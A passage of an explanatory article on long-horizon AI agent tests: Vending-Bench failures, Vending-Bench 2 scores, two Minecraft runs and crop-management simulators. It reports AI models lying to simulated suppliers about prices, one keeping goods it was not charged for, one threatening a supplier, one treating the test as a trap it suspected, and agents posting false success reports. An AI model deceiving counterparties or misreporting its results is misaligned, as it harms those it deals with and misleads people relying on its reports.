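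The mistake was easiest to repair at the start, when, as Backlund and Petersson point out, a person could have waited for the delivery email or checked the storage again later. Repairing it would still have cost little at message 411, when the agent had, by its own count, lost $24 in fees and had $476 left, enough for another 238 days. But the agent had stopped working, and it answered later prompts with notices that the business was dead, or not at all, until the run ended at message 1,076.

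Unlike a dry tile on a farm, the failed restock produced an error message, so Sonnet detected a problem immediately. But it misdiagnosed the problem, and each new action was reasonable enough given the wrong diagnosis.

Backlund and Petersson found that most failures began with the same mistake, treating goods in transit as delivered, but the models reacted to it differently. After making this mistake in its worst run, o3-mini later began writing its commands as ordinary sentences, which the scaffold couldn't carry out, and did so for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods came, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then wrote to the supplier every day, threatening legal action and eventually cutting the notice period from 30 days to one second.

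In one documented run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after declaring its business a failure at message 245 and doing nothing useful for hundreds of messages. While writing a story about itself, it checked its inbox again and noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock. It sent the sub-agent back to the machine and made some sales. It could have compared the two dates and corrected its mistake at any point after the email arrived.

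### Whether a full memory explains the collapses

Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input length can't be the only reason the agents broke down. Language models often get worse as their input gets longer, so the paper compares the day each model's memory filled up, at 30,000 tokens of history, with the day its sales stopped. Across the nine models, the correlation was only 0.167. Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its memory was full, and Haiku's stopped 24 days before.

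The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 but didn't fill its memory until day 111, which is far from the pattern of the other models. Its average and worst results are also identical, which suggests the figures come from a single run. The correlation among the remaining eight models is 0.81.

That higher figure doesn't show that a full memory causes collapse either. An agent that uses few messages per day takes more days to fill its memory and also gets through more days before anything goes wrong, so the two numbers would tend to rise together anyway. The long gap for Sonnet is better evidence, because its input had stopped growing weeks before its sales stopped.

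A full memory can also make the agent lose a supplier's address or the date of an order, because once the 30,000 tokens are used up, each new message pushes out an old one. In seven of the nine models, sales stopped after the memory had filled, and in three of those it happened within a week. The abstract of *Vending-Bench* suggests that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits", which is a stronger claim than the test supports. It does fit the delivery mistake, though, since Sonnet remembered when its order was due but acted on the date a few hours too early.

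Backlund and Petersson also varied the memory directly, giving GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens. The agents with more memory earned less. Cradle's developers saw a similar effect when they gave GPT-4o a longer history, but the Vending-Bench result comes from one small model whose earnings varied widely from run to run. The agents with little memory didn't use their notes noticeably more than the others, so note-taking can't explain why they earned more.

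### A full year with less honest suppliers

All of those models and the test itself are now out of date. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page describes the test's replacement, which lasts a full simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the final bank balance, so unsold stock no longer counts. Suppliers may overcharge or change the terms of a deal, deliveries can be late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. Customers sometimes demand refunds, but the agent has better tools for notes and reminders than in the original test.

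According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, the scaffold keeps 69,000 tokens of history and automatically trims the rest. Andon Labs puts a model's output over the year at 60 to 100 million tokens, so the retained history holds roughly a thousandth of the model's work at a time.

The newest scores come from two more sources. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports runs from September. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short video report from a Chinese technology outlet, relays the results Andon Labs had posted by mid-November. The table shows selected scores, with the spread between runs where Andon Labs gives it.

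| Model | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 ± $1,346 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.5 | $3,887 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page lists scores too, but it takes them from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so it isn't an independent check.

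### Whether agents still collapse

Among the best models, early collapses like those in 2025 seem to have stopped. An agent that gave up in the first weeks would pay the fee until its money ran out and finish near zero. The published spreads rule out such a run. With five runs, none can be more than four standard errors below the average. Even if the figure after the ± is a standard error, the reading that allows the most variation, GPT-6 Astra's worst run ended above $11,200. The same calculation shows that every run by the ten models that led the leaderboard in September ended with at least $2,100. An agent could still have made good money until autumn and then stopped, but Andon Labs reports that the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year.

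Grok 4.3, a weaker model, averaged $35, about what an agent would have left if it had never opened for business. It is impossible to tell from that average alone whether the agent gave up, overpaid its suppliers or lost money some other way. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents another vending test, argues that final balances in general reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

Models still hold small false beliefs. According to Andon Labs, they "misremember prices all the time", so its staff count a false statement to a supplier as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In 2025, one wrong belief about a delivery could end a business. The leading models of 2026 evidently keep trading despite factual mistakes, but a wrong price is a milder error than a missing delivery, so this doesn't prove that they have become better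 at recovering from the same mistake.

### What separates good runs from bad ones now

Andon Labs says the top models share two traits. They work steadily, and they buy at good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, placed only small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, according to 新智元, and bargained so weakly that it paid 40% more for the same goods. It also had trouble remembering things. It finished twelfth, with nearly $7,000 less than Gemini 4 Carbon.

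Fable 5.2 also suspected that it was being tested. It recalled the original paper's description of how the simulation sets demand, and it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. Andon Labs thinks the model's reluctance to take risks explains only part of its low score. If a model can recall how the simulation works, its score depends partly on how it uses that knowledge, so the score is a less clear measure of coherence over a year.

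Dishonesty also complicates the scores. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00 for a soda. It was actually paying $1.35, and the current supplier had refused to go down to $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers too, and kept goods it hadn't been charged for. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had reported that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less. Lying can lower an agent's costs, but it isn't necessary for a high score. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it still earned more than GPT-6 Sol.

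Vending-Bench 2 is therefore partly a test of bargaining. Two agents that restock the machine every day of the year can finish thousands of dollars apart because one pays less for its soda.

Andon Labs has also begun to test agents outside a simulation. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up and run real businesses. Eight of the businesses listed on the benchmark's page in early December, including a translation service and a printer of funeral programmes, had each made at most four sales and lost money. With so few customers, the agents running them have hardly any daily routine to keep up.

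## Two long Minecraft runs in 2026: one stalled after a loss, one recovered from 605 deaths

In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed a working business over a delivery that was only late. In September 2026, a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had been playing Minecraft, a game of mining, building and survival, for days when an explosion destroyed its rarest items. It then spent hours growing potatoes. A month later, Google DeepMind reported that four agents running on its Gemini 4 Argon model had finished the same game as a team after dying 605 times.

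Crops in Minecraft don't die when a season ends, so a player can't fail by being a day late. A player can still fail by losing supplies as fast as they come in, or by no longer pursuing the goal.

### From bare hands to the Ender Dragon

A new Minecraft player starts with nothing in a randomly generated wilderness. The game sets no compulsory goal, but players usually consider it finished once they kill the Ender Dragon, a monster in a separate dimension called the End. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) note in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that the researchers behind MineDojo, a Minecraft test platform, named killing the dragon as one of their moonshot goals in 2022.

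The player first makes tools from wood, stone and iron, then builds a portal to the Nether, a dimension full of fire and lava. There the player kills blazes, monsters that guard fortresses, for blaze rods, each of which makes two portions of blaze powder. Other monsters, called endermen, drop ender pearls. One pearl and one portion of powder make an Eye of Ender. A thrown eye flies towards the nearest stronghold, an underground structure containing an inactive portal to the End, which the player activates by setting twelve eyes into its frame. In the End, ten crystals on tall pillars heal the dragon until the player destroys them.

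| Stage | Needs from earlier stages | Can the player lose it again? | Gemini team first reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron tools | Wood, stone, fuel | Yes | 0 h 14 min |
| Nether portal | Lava, water, flint, iron | Rarely | 1 h 42 min |
| Ender pearls | A weapon or shelter | Yes | 3 h 06 min |
| Blaze rods | The Nether portal, a weapon | Yes | 4 h 17 min |
| Eyes of Ender | One pearl and one portion of powder each | Yes | 10 h 43 min |
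| End portal lit | Twelve eyes | No | 13 h 17 min |
| All ten crystals destroyed | The End portal, something to climb with | No | 26 h 34 min |
| Dragon killed | Weapons, and the crystals gone | No | 27 h 14 min |

The player has the most to lose in the middle of this chain. Rods, pearls and eyes are kept in the inventory or a chest until the portal is complete, and the player can lose all of them in one accident. Once the twelve eyes are in the frame, nobody can remove them. After that, a player who dies loses time and equipment but can still enter the End.

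### What a death or an explosion takes away

A player who dies drops everything they were carrying and reappears at the bed they last slept in, or at the world's starting point if that bed is gone. The dropped items vanish after five minutes unless someone picks them up, and fire, lava or an explosion can destroy them sooner.

The player can recover from all of these losses, unlike the loss of a withered cauliflower. Blazes and Endermen keep appearing, so the player can always gather more of what they drop, and the portals and fortresses stay where they are. The player loses only the time spent gathering.

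Rescuing dropped items can save much of that time. Suppose a player carries the whole stock home and dies on half of these trips (an illustrative figure). If the player loses the goods at every death, they have to gather the stock twice on average. If a teammate saves the goods after four in five deaths, the average falls to about 1.1 times. A lone player can also try to rescue the goods, but has to get back from the bed within five minutes.

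### GPT-6 Astra's chest

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, ran GPT-6 Astra in Minecraft for 141 hours and streamed the test live. Astra seems to have played from the screen image, using ordinary computer controls. That should suit it, since OpenAI bills it as the world's best computer-use model.

IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports in *Vals AI评测GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra built a semi-automatic blaze farm and collected six blaze rods. It killed several Endermen in the Nether and took three ender pearls. It then put all its rare items into a wooden chest beside its bed at camp. A creeper, a monster that walks up to players and explodes, blew up the chest and the bed.

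Six rods make twelve portions of powder, enough for the twelve eyes. Astra had three pearls and needed about nine more. Its progress matched the first few hours of the Gemini team's timetable for a 27-hour game, and the stronghold and the dragon were still ahead.

Accounts of the explosion differ slightly. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* first says that Astra died and lost its gear, but then describes the destruction of the chest and the bed. It also quotes Vals AI's commentary, in which Astra discovers the loss "later, on a coincidentally rainy day". A broken chest normally spills its contents, so some of the items may have lain on the ground for a few minutes, and an agent that came back at once might have saved them.

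Astra lost its stock, equipment and bed, but probably not the means of replacing the rods. Creepers don't appear in the Nether, so the blaze farm there should have been untouched, and any notes on the route to it would still have been correct. A new bed takes three blocks of wool and three planks. Tom's Hardware therefore overstates the damage when it writes that losing the bed as well effectively reset Astra's progress to zero.

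### Hours of potatoes

After the explosion, Astra stopped exploring and fighting and spent several hours only planting and harvesting potatoes. IT之家 reports that viewers kept urging it to move on, though it isn't clear that Astra could read their messages. It repeatedly told itself to carry important items and never leave them in an unprotected chest. It also mistook sugar cane for a creeper, then reminded itself that the tall green thing ahead was sugar cane.

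Both reports describe this in human terms, as defeat or something like trauma. IT之家 adds that researchers haven't settled whether the model was imitating an emotion or its behaviour had simply degraded. Growing food is a sensible start after such a loss, because a player who has eaten well recovers health, and Astra would need health to fight blazes again. Several hours of farming is much harder to justify. Astra did well by the standard of the Stardew Valley tests, since it kept planting and harvesting without stopping, but the potatoes were only useful as supplies for a trip it didn't make.

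One possible cause is Astra's own warnings. If its scaffold showed it these warnings before each action, it would have repeatedly read reasons to stay near home. Something similar happened in Vending-Bench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet's messages about its business being closed kept it from running the business. This explanation for Astra is only a guess, and testing it would require rerunning Astra from just after the explosion with the warnings removed.

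The time left in the test may also have limited how much Astra could recover. According to IT之家, the lost items represented more than a hundred hours of work. If so, at most about forty hours remained, and Astra would have had to gather everything again at more than twice its earlier speed. That is quite possible for an agent that already has a blaze farm and knows the way. It is unclear whether Astra knew when the test would end.

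Astra's new rule about chests was doubtful too. Carrying everything protects the items from a creeper at the camp, but the agent risks losing them whenever it dies while traveling, which happened to the Gemini agents far more often. Astra could have walled in the chest or lit the area so that monsters didn't appear there. It could also have built an ender chest, which creepers can't destroy, using eight blocks of obsidian and one of its three pearls.

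### Four agents and 605 deaths

Each Gemini agent acted by writing short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library that controls a Minecraft character. A program might make the character walk to a place and mine all the iron within 16 blocks. Afterwards, instead of a screen image, the agent read a text report of its position, health and belongings, or of the error that had stopped the program. It then wrote the next program. Mineflayer handles basic actions and finds routes around obstacles, but it contains no strategy.

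Faldor and colleagues gave the agents one paragraph about the game, telling them to defeat the Ender Dragon by any means within the rules and to divide the work as they liked. The agents' general instructions, the same for any task, were to check the result of every action, build reusable tools and record lessons in memory, which was part private and part shared with the whole team. An agent's history was shortened when it grew too long, so the agent had to save anything it would need later to memory.

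Ten minutes into the run, an agent called janesick proposed how to divide the work. Another, auratian, answered with a different plan, and the team soon settled into roles. Gyldenia looked for food, beds and flint, bulicame went for diamonds, janesick made iron tools, and auratian prepared the Nether portal, which the team lit after 1 hour 42 minutes.

The paper hardly mentions food again. Gyldenia gathered bread along with other supplies, but the paper doesn't describe a farm. The team may not have needed one, because hunger can't kill a player on Easy difficulty and players respawn with a full hunger bar. With 605 deaths in 27 hours, each agent died about every eleven minutes on average, often too soon to get hungry. The run involved a long production chain over 81 game days, but the agents had no chore they had to do every day, so it provides little evidence about tending crops.

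The team got its first blaze rod after 4 hours 17 minutes, but needed more than six hours to turn rods into its first Eye of Ender back in the ordinary world. Janesick burned to death while carrying twelve portions of powder. A Ghast, a flying monster, destroyed a pile of dropped items with a fireball. Auratian then posted a rule for the others, and two minutes later janesick added the cause and a fix.

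Janesick then located the stronghold by throwing an eye of ender from each of two places, recording the direction each one flew, and calculating where the two lines crossed. The calculated point was 43 metres from the actual portal room, which was 1.3 kilometres from the team's village.

The team still had to move the twelve eyes that distance, and auratian carried all of them. Keeping everything in one place was the same risk Astra had taken with its chest, and auratian drowned and dropped the eyes. But bulicame was only 8 metres away. Janesick and auratian each sent it the eyes' exact location and the minute they would vanish, and it picked up all twelve with two and a half minutes to spare. If bulicame had been farther away, the team might have had to collect twelve pearls and twelve portions of powder again.

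### Fourteen hours in the End

The agents spent half the run on the dragon, which killed them 69 times. Between attempts, they read the dragon's internal state through Mineflayer and wrote down rules, such as never waiting on the platform where players arrive. When the dragon got stuck, they found they could reset it by leaving the End. The quickest way out was to die, so all four jumped into the void within six minutes of one another and respawned at their beds.

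The team lost more than seven hours to a mistake in strategy. The agents entered the End after about 13 and a half hours and began fighting the dragon, but they had almost no chance of wearing it down because the crystals kept healing it to full health. Auratian pointed this out about 21 hours into the run, and also worked out how to reach the crystals without a pickaxe, by stacking dirt beside each pillar and climbing it. The team destroyed all ten crystals over the next four hours and forty minutes, and killed the dragon 39 minutes after destroying the last one.

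The role of the crystals is among the best-known facts about this fight, and Faldor and colleagues write that Gemini 4 Argon knows a great deal about Minecraft from its training data. The agents could very likely have explained the rule if asked, but for a long time they didn't act on it, like a model that can recite how to grow a parsnip but doesn't water it. The mistake took up about a quarter of the run, but the agents didn't lose the game because the portal stayed open.

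It is harder to tell how much the shared memory helped. The agents wrote many rules after bad experiences, but Faldor and colleagues didn't run the team without its memory, and the agents may have repeated many mistakes across their 605 deaths. The clearest evidence that the memory helped is in their code. Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in how Mineflayer crafts items. All four agents then used a function containing the fix, which appears in 655 later programs, almost a quarter of the total.

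The team of four agents finished the game in 27 hours, while human players take a median of 45 hours, according to HowLongToBeat figures cited in the paper. Counted together, the agents played for about 109 player-hours, more than twice the human median. Faldor and colleagues estimate that the run cost about $520 up to the win, at the model's introductory prices.

### What changes when the agent writes a program

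An agent that waters a field by choosing one action after another has to get the same decision right every day. If it can write code, it decides once how to water, and the program repeats the routine. The agent has far fewer chances to forget, but any mistake in the program recurs on every run.

An agent that waters a cauliflower by hand and misses 5% of days has a 0.54 chance of a ripe plant if there are no spare days. If it instead writes a program to water the plant every morning, and the program has a 5% chance of being faulty (again an illustrative figure), the chance of a ripe plant is 0.95, because one correct program covers every day.

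With two spare days, the program loses its advantage. The agent that waters by hand now fails only 3% of the time, because it can miss two days and still succeed. The program still fails 5% of the time, because a faulty program leaves the plant dry every day. To do better, an agent using the program has to check the soil after the first run. If this catches four out of five faulty programs in time, the chance of failure drops to 1%.

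Stardew Valley players can automate watering without any code. A basic sprinkler, made from one copper bar and one iron bar, waters the four tiles next to it every morning. Four of them can cover the mayor's fifteen parsnips, so the player only has to water by hand on the day of sowing. As with a program, the difficult part comes first, because the player has to mine and smelt the metal and place each sprinkler correctly. If one is a tile out of place and the player relies on it, a plant stays dry every morning until it rains or the player notices. A sprinkler only waters, whereas a program can also check which tiles are dry, skip rainy days and report a plant that has stopped growing.

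Orak's command for watering every plant works like such a program, except that the benchmark's developers wrote it and made sure it worked. The Gemini agents had to write and debug their own, and 22% of their 2,783 programs ended in an error. A program that ends in an error message does fairly little harm, because the agent knows at once that something went wrong. Programs that finish normally but do the wrong thing are more dangerous. One of auratian's programs posted a false report of success in the team chat because it sent the message regardless of the result. Auratian corrected the report two minutes later, calling the mistake "an unguarded script branch". In another case, janesick's report that it was back with twelve portions of blaze powder appeared one second after it had burned to death, and gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

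These false reports resemble the error in StarDojo's fertiliser run, where an agent gave the wrong command and carried on as if it had worked. The Gemini agents had instructions to check results and shared a chat with their teammates. They caught both errors quickly, but the paper gives no count of false reports that nobody caught.

Automation also created extra work. A program that ran past its time limit could leave code running in the background, which might interfere with the next program. The agents wrote a counter that made the leftover code stop itself, and more than half of their programs refer to the counter.

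The agents mostly wrote short programs instead of leaving routines running. The median of the 2,783 programs ran for 33.5 seconds, after which the agent read the result and wrote another. Loops inside the programs, such as one that mined block after block, handled the repetitive work, along with 42 helper functions that the agents kept available between programs. The agents still had to decide what to do next every minute or two, and for seven hours they kept choosing to attack the dragon without touching its crystals.

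### Why the two runs are not a fair comparison

The two tests differed in almost every respect, so they don't establish that Gemini 4 Argon recovers from setbacks better than GPT-6 Astra.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon team |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 1 | 4 |
| Observations | Apparently the picture on the screen | Text, including blocks hidden behind rock |
| Actions | Apparently ordinary computer controls | Programs, with route-finding supplied |
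| Difficulty | Above Peaceful, since creepers appeared | Easy |
| Length | 141 hours | 27 hours 14 minutes |
| Player-hours | 141 | About 109 |
| Number of runs | 1 | 1 |

The interface alone could account for much of the gap. Mineflayer gives an agent the exact position of every block and creature around it, so a Gemini agent would never confuse sugar cane with a creeper. Faldor and colleagues write that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse "remains much harder". Changing the scaffold can also greatly change one model's score. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that Astra hadn't seen before, it scored 62.7% at its highest effort setting with one scaffold and 98.6% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

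A team is also less likely than a lone player to stall completely. If each agent had a 30% chance of getting stuck in a safe routine after a bad loss, independently of the others, all four members of a team would get stuck less than 1% of the time. One Gemini agent could have farmed potatoes for hours while the others went on to the End. A teammate can also pick up what another player drops, as bulicame did with the twelve eyes. Astra played alone, so nobody could do that for it.

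Two hobby projects that Faldor and colleagues cite suggest that killing the dragon doesn't require a team. In September 2026, a single agent running on Claude Opus 5 did it on Normal difficulty, which is harder than Easy, but it had 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. The other project paired a planning model with a second model that chose the actions. The project's name suggests that the planner was Astra. If so, the model that stalled in Vals AI's test helped kill the dragon in a different scaffold. That game used a world chosen for speedrunning and was set to Peaceful, where neither creepers nor blazes appear, so it probably left out both the danger that stopped Astra and part of the production chain.

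Each of the two long runs was also a single trial. Faldor and colleagues report that theirs was the first launch they tried, so they didn't pick the best of many, but a system that succeeds in only one run in five still has a one-in-five chance of succeeding on its first. Astra might have got much further without the creeper explosion. What it did afterwards is more informative than the explosion itself, but shows how it responded to only one accident.

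Nobody seems to have repeated either run, with the same model or a newer one. Researchers could test recovery by saving a game when an agent has its rods and pearls, destroying the chest, and measuring how long the agent takes to set out for the Nether again. Repeating this from the same saved game, with different models and with or without the agent's own notes, would separate the agent's response to the loss from the chance timing of the loss.

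## Crop-growth simulators: a whole season of decisions under realistic rules

The farming games use simplified rules for how plants grow. Agronomists have built more realistic simulators to forecast harvests, and in 2026 two research groups let language models manage the simulated fields. At each step, the models received a list of measurements and chose how much fertiliser or water to apply, or which crop to plant. They did not have to read a screen or walk anywhere.

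### How a simulated crop grows

WOFOST (World Food Studies) is a crop model used in Europe's yield forecasting system. According to Wageningen University & Research's *WOFOST* page, it calculates each day how much light the leaves absorb, how much new material the plant makes from it, and how much of that material goes to the roots, leaves, stems and harvested part. If the soil is too dry, the plant closes its pores and takes in less carbon dioxide. A plant that can draw only 80% of the water it would normally use makes 80% of the sugars it otherwise would that day. Soil that is too wet also slows growth, because the roots lack oxygen.

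A missed watering in Stardew Valley delays the crop by a day but doesn't make it smaller. In WOFOST, the crop's development depends mainly on temperature, so a dry wheat field still matures at about the same time but yields less. The loss depends on when the dry spell comes. A dry week early in the season leaves the plant with fewer leaves to catch light later, while one after flowering directly reduces the grain, which by then receives most of the new growth.

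*WOFOSTGym* (Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern, 2025) presents software that lets a program manage a crop simulated by WOFOST day by day, using historical weather. Doing nothing is often the right choice, because too much fertiliser makes the plant grow stems and leaves at the expense of the harvested part, and rain or irrigation can wash fertiliser away. The effect on the yield appears only months later. WOFOST leaves out weeds, pests, frost and disease, so a real field would need more attention.

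### GPT-5.6 Luna manages wheat for 241 days

*Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, September 2026) reported a test of language-model agents on a 241-day wheat season in WOFOSTGym. Each day, the agents received 15 measurements of the weather, soil and crop and chose one of 17 actions. They could do nothing, or apply nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium or water in one of four amounts.

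OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna played four roles:

- The manager combined the day's reports into a summary but could not choose an action.
- The decision agent chose the action and the amount.
- The revision agent could raise or lower the amount.
- The reflection agent assessed the results of earlier actions and advised the other three.

Ordinary code prepared the reports and blocked invalid commands. A season took 964 calls to the model, or four per day, and about 24 million tokens. Doing nothing is often right in this task, but oddly, the revision agent could not cancel an action. If the decision agent chose to irrigate a field that needed no water, the revision agent could only reduce the amount.

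Kaushik and colleagues compared the agents with three baselines. One did nothing all season, and another applied small, fixed amounts at set growth stages. The third was a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats a task many times and adjusts itself to raise its score. It trained for about a million simulated days, or roughly 4,100 seasons, all with the same soil and the 2000 weather from one site in South Dakota. The researchers then tested the network and the agents in that same setting, and again with different soil and the 1984 weather from Belgium.

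| Test | Manager of the field | Yield (kg/ha) | Fertiliser (kg/ha) | Irrigation (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota, 2000 | Language-model agents | 4,152 | 152 | 21 |
| South Dakota, 2000 | Trained network | 5,976 | 954 | 141 |
| Belgium, 1984 | Language-model agents | 6,519 | 214 | 28.5 |
| Belgium, 1984 | Trained network | 110 | 1,162 | 113 |

In South Dakota, the agents got 69% of the network's yield with about a sixth of the fertiliser. Based on the largest and smallest amounts available, the network must have applied something on at least 192 of the 241 days, while the agents must have done nothing on at least 123.

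The agents may even have done better than the network once fertiliser and water use are deducted from yield. *AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) subtracts 3.5 kg of crop for each kilogram of nitrogen, 5.5 for phosphorus, 2.25 for potassium and 0.5 for each centimetre of water. At those rates, the agents would have had about 3,680 kg/ha left and the network about 2,600. The comparison is a little unfair to the network, which was apparently trained to maximise yield alone, with no reward for saving fertiliser.

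The network's collapse in Belgium is weak evidence against reinforcement learning. It was trained on only one season, so it could score well by learning what worked on each date without reacting to the weather. WOFOSTGym can vary the weather, crop and soil during training to avoid this. Kaushik and colleagues also report only one yield per test, with no spread between runs. They credit the reflection agent with helping the others adapt, but they didn't run the scaffold without it. GPT-5.6 Luna might have done as well with the daily measurements alone.

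It isn't clear from this study whether the agents beat the fixed schedule by a useful margin. Kaushik and colleagues show the schedule's yields only in charts, and their written results compare the agents only with the network. The schedule used only 48 kg/ha of fertiliser and 2 cm of water for the whole season. In South Dakota, at the prices above, the agents' extra inputs would cost as much as about 310 kg/ha of the crop is worth, so the agents would need to harvest at least that much more than the schedule to justify the extra decisions.

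### AgriManager and the 19-year rotation

AgriManager, published in November 2026, allows a clearer comparison. Gui and colleagues combined WOFOST with two other simulators, DSSAT and Cycles, and tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, before and after reinforcement learning. In most tasks, the model decides on fertiliser and water about every ten days for one season. In the rotation task, it chooses once a year whether to plant corn or soybeans, and in which week, to earn as much as possible over 19 years.

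The table shows average results for the version of the model that reasons before it answers. Except in the rotation, results are in tonnes of crop per hectare, minus the cost of inputs.

| Task | Doing nothing | Scripted schedule | Qwen3-4B, untrained | Qwen3-4B, trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potatoes (WOFOST) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 6.18 | 8.55 |
| Chickpeas (WOFOST) | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 2.06 |
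| Corn (WOFOST) | 0.12 | 2.22 | 5.03 | 6.41 |
| Corn (DSSAT) | 1.07 | 7.36 | 1.07 | 6.97 |
| Corn (Cycles) | 4.27 | 10.83 | 10.71 | 11.35 |
| 19-year rotation (Cycles) | $10,891 | $28,555 | $13,752 | $29,826 |

The rotation tests foresight most directly. Corn often earns more than soybeans in a single year. In one example from Gui and colleagues, corn brought in $1,592 one year and soybeans $978 the next. But corn needs a lot of nitrogen from the soil, and soybeans help restore it. The "doing nothing" baseline, which here plants corn in the earliest week every year, earned only about $570 a year.

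The simple schedule for this task alternates the two crops, starting with the higher-priced one, and uses the same planting week every year regardless of soil conditions. Untrained Qwen3-4B earned less than half as much when it reasoned before answering, even though the prompt included an explanation of what soybeans do for the soil and a warning against always choosing the higher-priced crop. It earned more, $20,451, without reasoning. After training, the reasoning version beat the schedule by only 4%. Although the task covers 19 years, most of the planning consists of alternating the crops.

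For corn in DSSAT, the schedule is a list of three nitrogen applications and 16 irrigations, each on a set day after planting. It still scored slightly higher than the trained model that reasoned, though a version trained to answer directly reached 7.78. A grower could therefore plan this season quite well before sowing. (The untrained model's score is the same as doing nothing because none of its replies were in the required format, so it can't show whether the model could plan.)

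In WOFOST, untrained Qwen3-4B easily beat the schedule on potatoes and corn. The schedule adjusts to growth stage and soil readings but limits the total it applies, and on potatoes it did worse than doing nothing. Gui and colleagues call it conservative and did not tune it against experts, so these wins don't show that the crops need constant replanning. A better test would be to find the best fixed schedule for each crop and measure how much an agent improves on it, but neither study did this. Even rough schedules can be hard to beat over several years. Solow and colleagues found that their trained networks beat a two-weekly schedule on one season of wheat but couldn't match a monthly one on three seasons of jujube, a fruit tree.

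### When doing nothing becomes a trap

Training can also teach a model to do nothing when it should act. After training without reasoning, Qwen3-4B produced about 0.1 tonnes of potatoes per hectare, almost exactly what a field yields with no inputs. The version trained with reasoning produced 8.55 tonnes per hectare.

Gui and colleagues explain that an input lowers profit until it has added enough yield to cover its cost. In training, the model attempts each season four times and learns from the differences in profit. Once all four attempts do nothing, they earn the same profit, and the model has nothing to learn from. Gui and colleagues suggest that reasoning kept the attempts more varied, though they haven't isolated the cause.

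### Unfamiliar weather and unfamiliar farms

Gui and colleagues also trained neural networks on many seasons of ordinary weather, then tested them in drought and in unusually wet, hot or cold conditions. On potatoes in a drought, trained Qwen3-4B scored 6.8. A network trained on the same number of simulated seasons scored 3.3 with one learning pass over each batch of data and 7.8 with eight. The eight-pass network, whose results come from a single training run, beat the language model's average in nine of the ten combinations of crop and weather. The two scored roughly the same on crops that neither had trained on.

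None of these networks failed as Kaushik and colleagues' network did in Belgium, which suggests that the main problem there was training on a single season. Language models do have an advantage when the farm offers different measurements or actions, because they can read the new list in the prompt. An ordinary network has fixed inputs and outputs and can't run if they change. But this advantage doesn't guarantee good decisions. In four of six tests, training Qwen3-4B on one simulator made it perform worse on another than it had with no training. When the researchers hid the soil nutrient and moisture readings in another WOFOST test, its score on corn fell from 5.7 to 1.3.

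Nobody seems to have run either study's tests with GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models, which might avoid some of Qwen3-4B's errors, such as planting too much corn.

### Gradual losses and missed deadlines

A gradual penalty measures small lapses that a pass-or-fail test does not. Suppose a dry day halves that day's growth, and each of a season's 100 days contributes equally to the yield. An agent that misses 5% of its waterings loses 2.5% of the yield on average, and one that misses 10% loses 5%. If the same agents grow a cauliflower that must be watered every day to ripen in time, they succeed 54% and 28% of the time, respectively.

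The pass rates look further apart, but each run gives only a pass or a fail. Telling the two agents apart with reasonable confidence would take about 50 cauliflower runs for each, and StarDojo gave each model three. With yields measured under identical weather, about five seasons each would be enough, mostly because each season includes 100 waterings instead of 12. This assumes that the agents differ only in how often they forget to water. In a real test, a 2.5% difference could easily come from how much nitrogen they used.

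A good yield can also hide poor planning, because favourable weather or a simple schedule may account for most of it. And WOFOST barely tests whether an agent works backwards from a deadline and stops planting when too few days remain. A game like Stardew Valley is better for testing that, and for testing whether an agent keeps up a chore when one lapse is fatal.

The gradual score is more useful for judging longer-term choices, provided that researchers compare it with the scores from doing nothing and from following a well-tuned schedule in the same weather. The rotation task comes closest to providing this comparison. Untrained Qwen3-4B earned $13,752, more than the $10,891 from planting corn every year but half of what simply alternating the crops would have earned.

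## Is it planning that fails? Experiments that separate planning from seeing, acting and remembering

We can't tell why a cauliflower withered just by looking at the result. The agent may have sown it too late, planned correctly but then forgotten the plan, mistaken a dry tile for a wet one, or watered the tile next to it. Better planning would have helped only if the agent sowed too late.

To tell these causes apart, researchers can do part of the agent's job for it and run the task again. There are five main ways to do this:

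- Hand over the plan. The prompt states what to do on each day, so the agent doesn't have to work out a schedule.
- Hand over the state. A text lists which plants are dry, so the agent doesn't have to read the screen.
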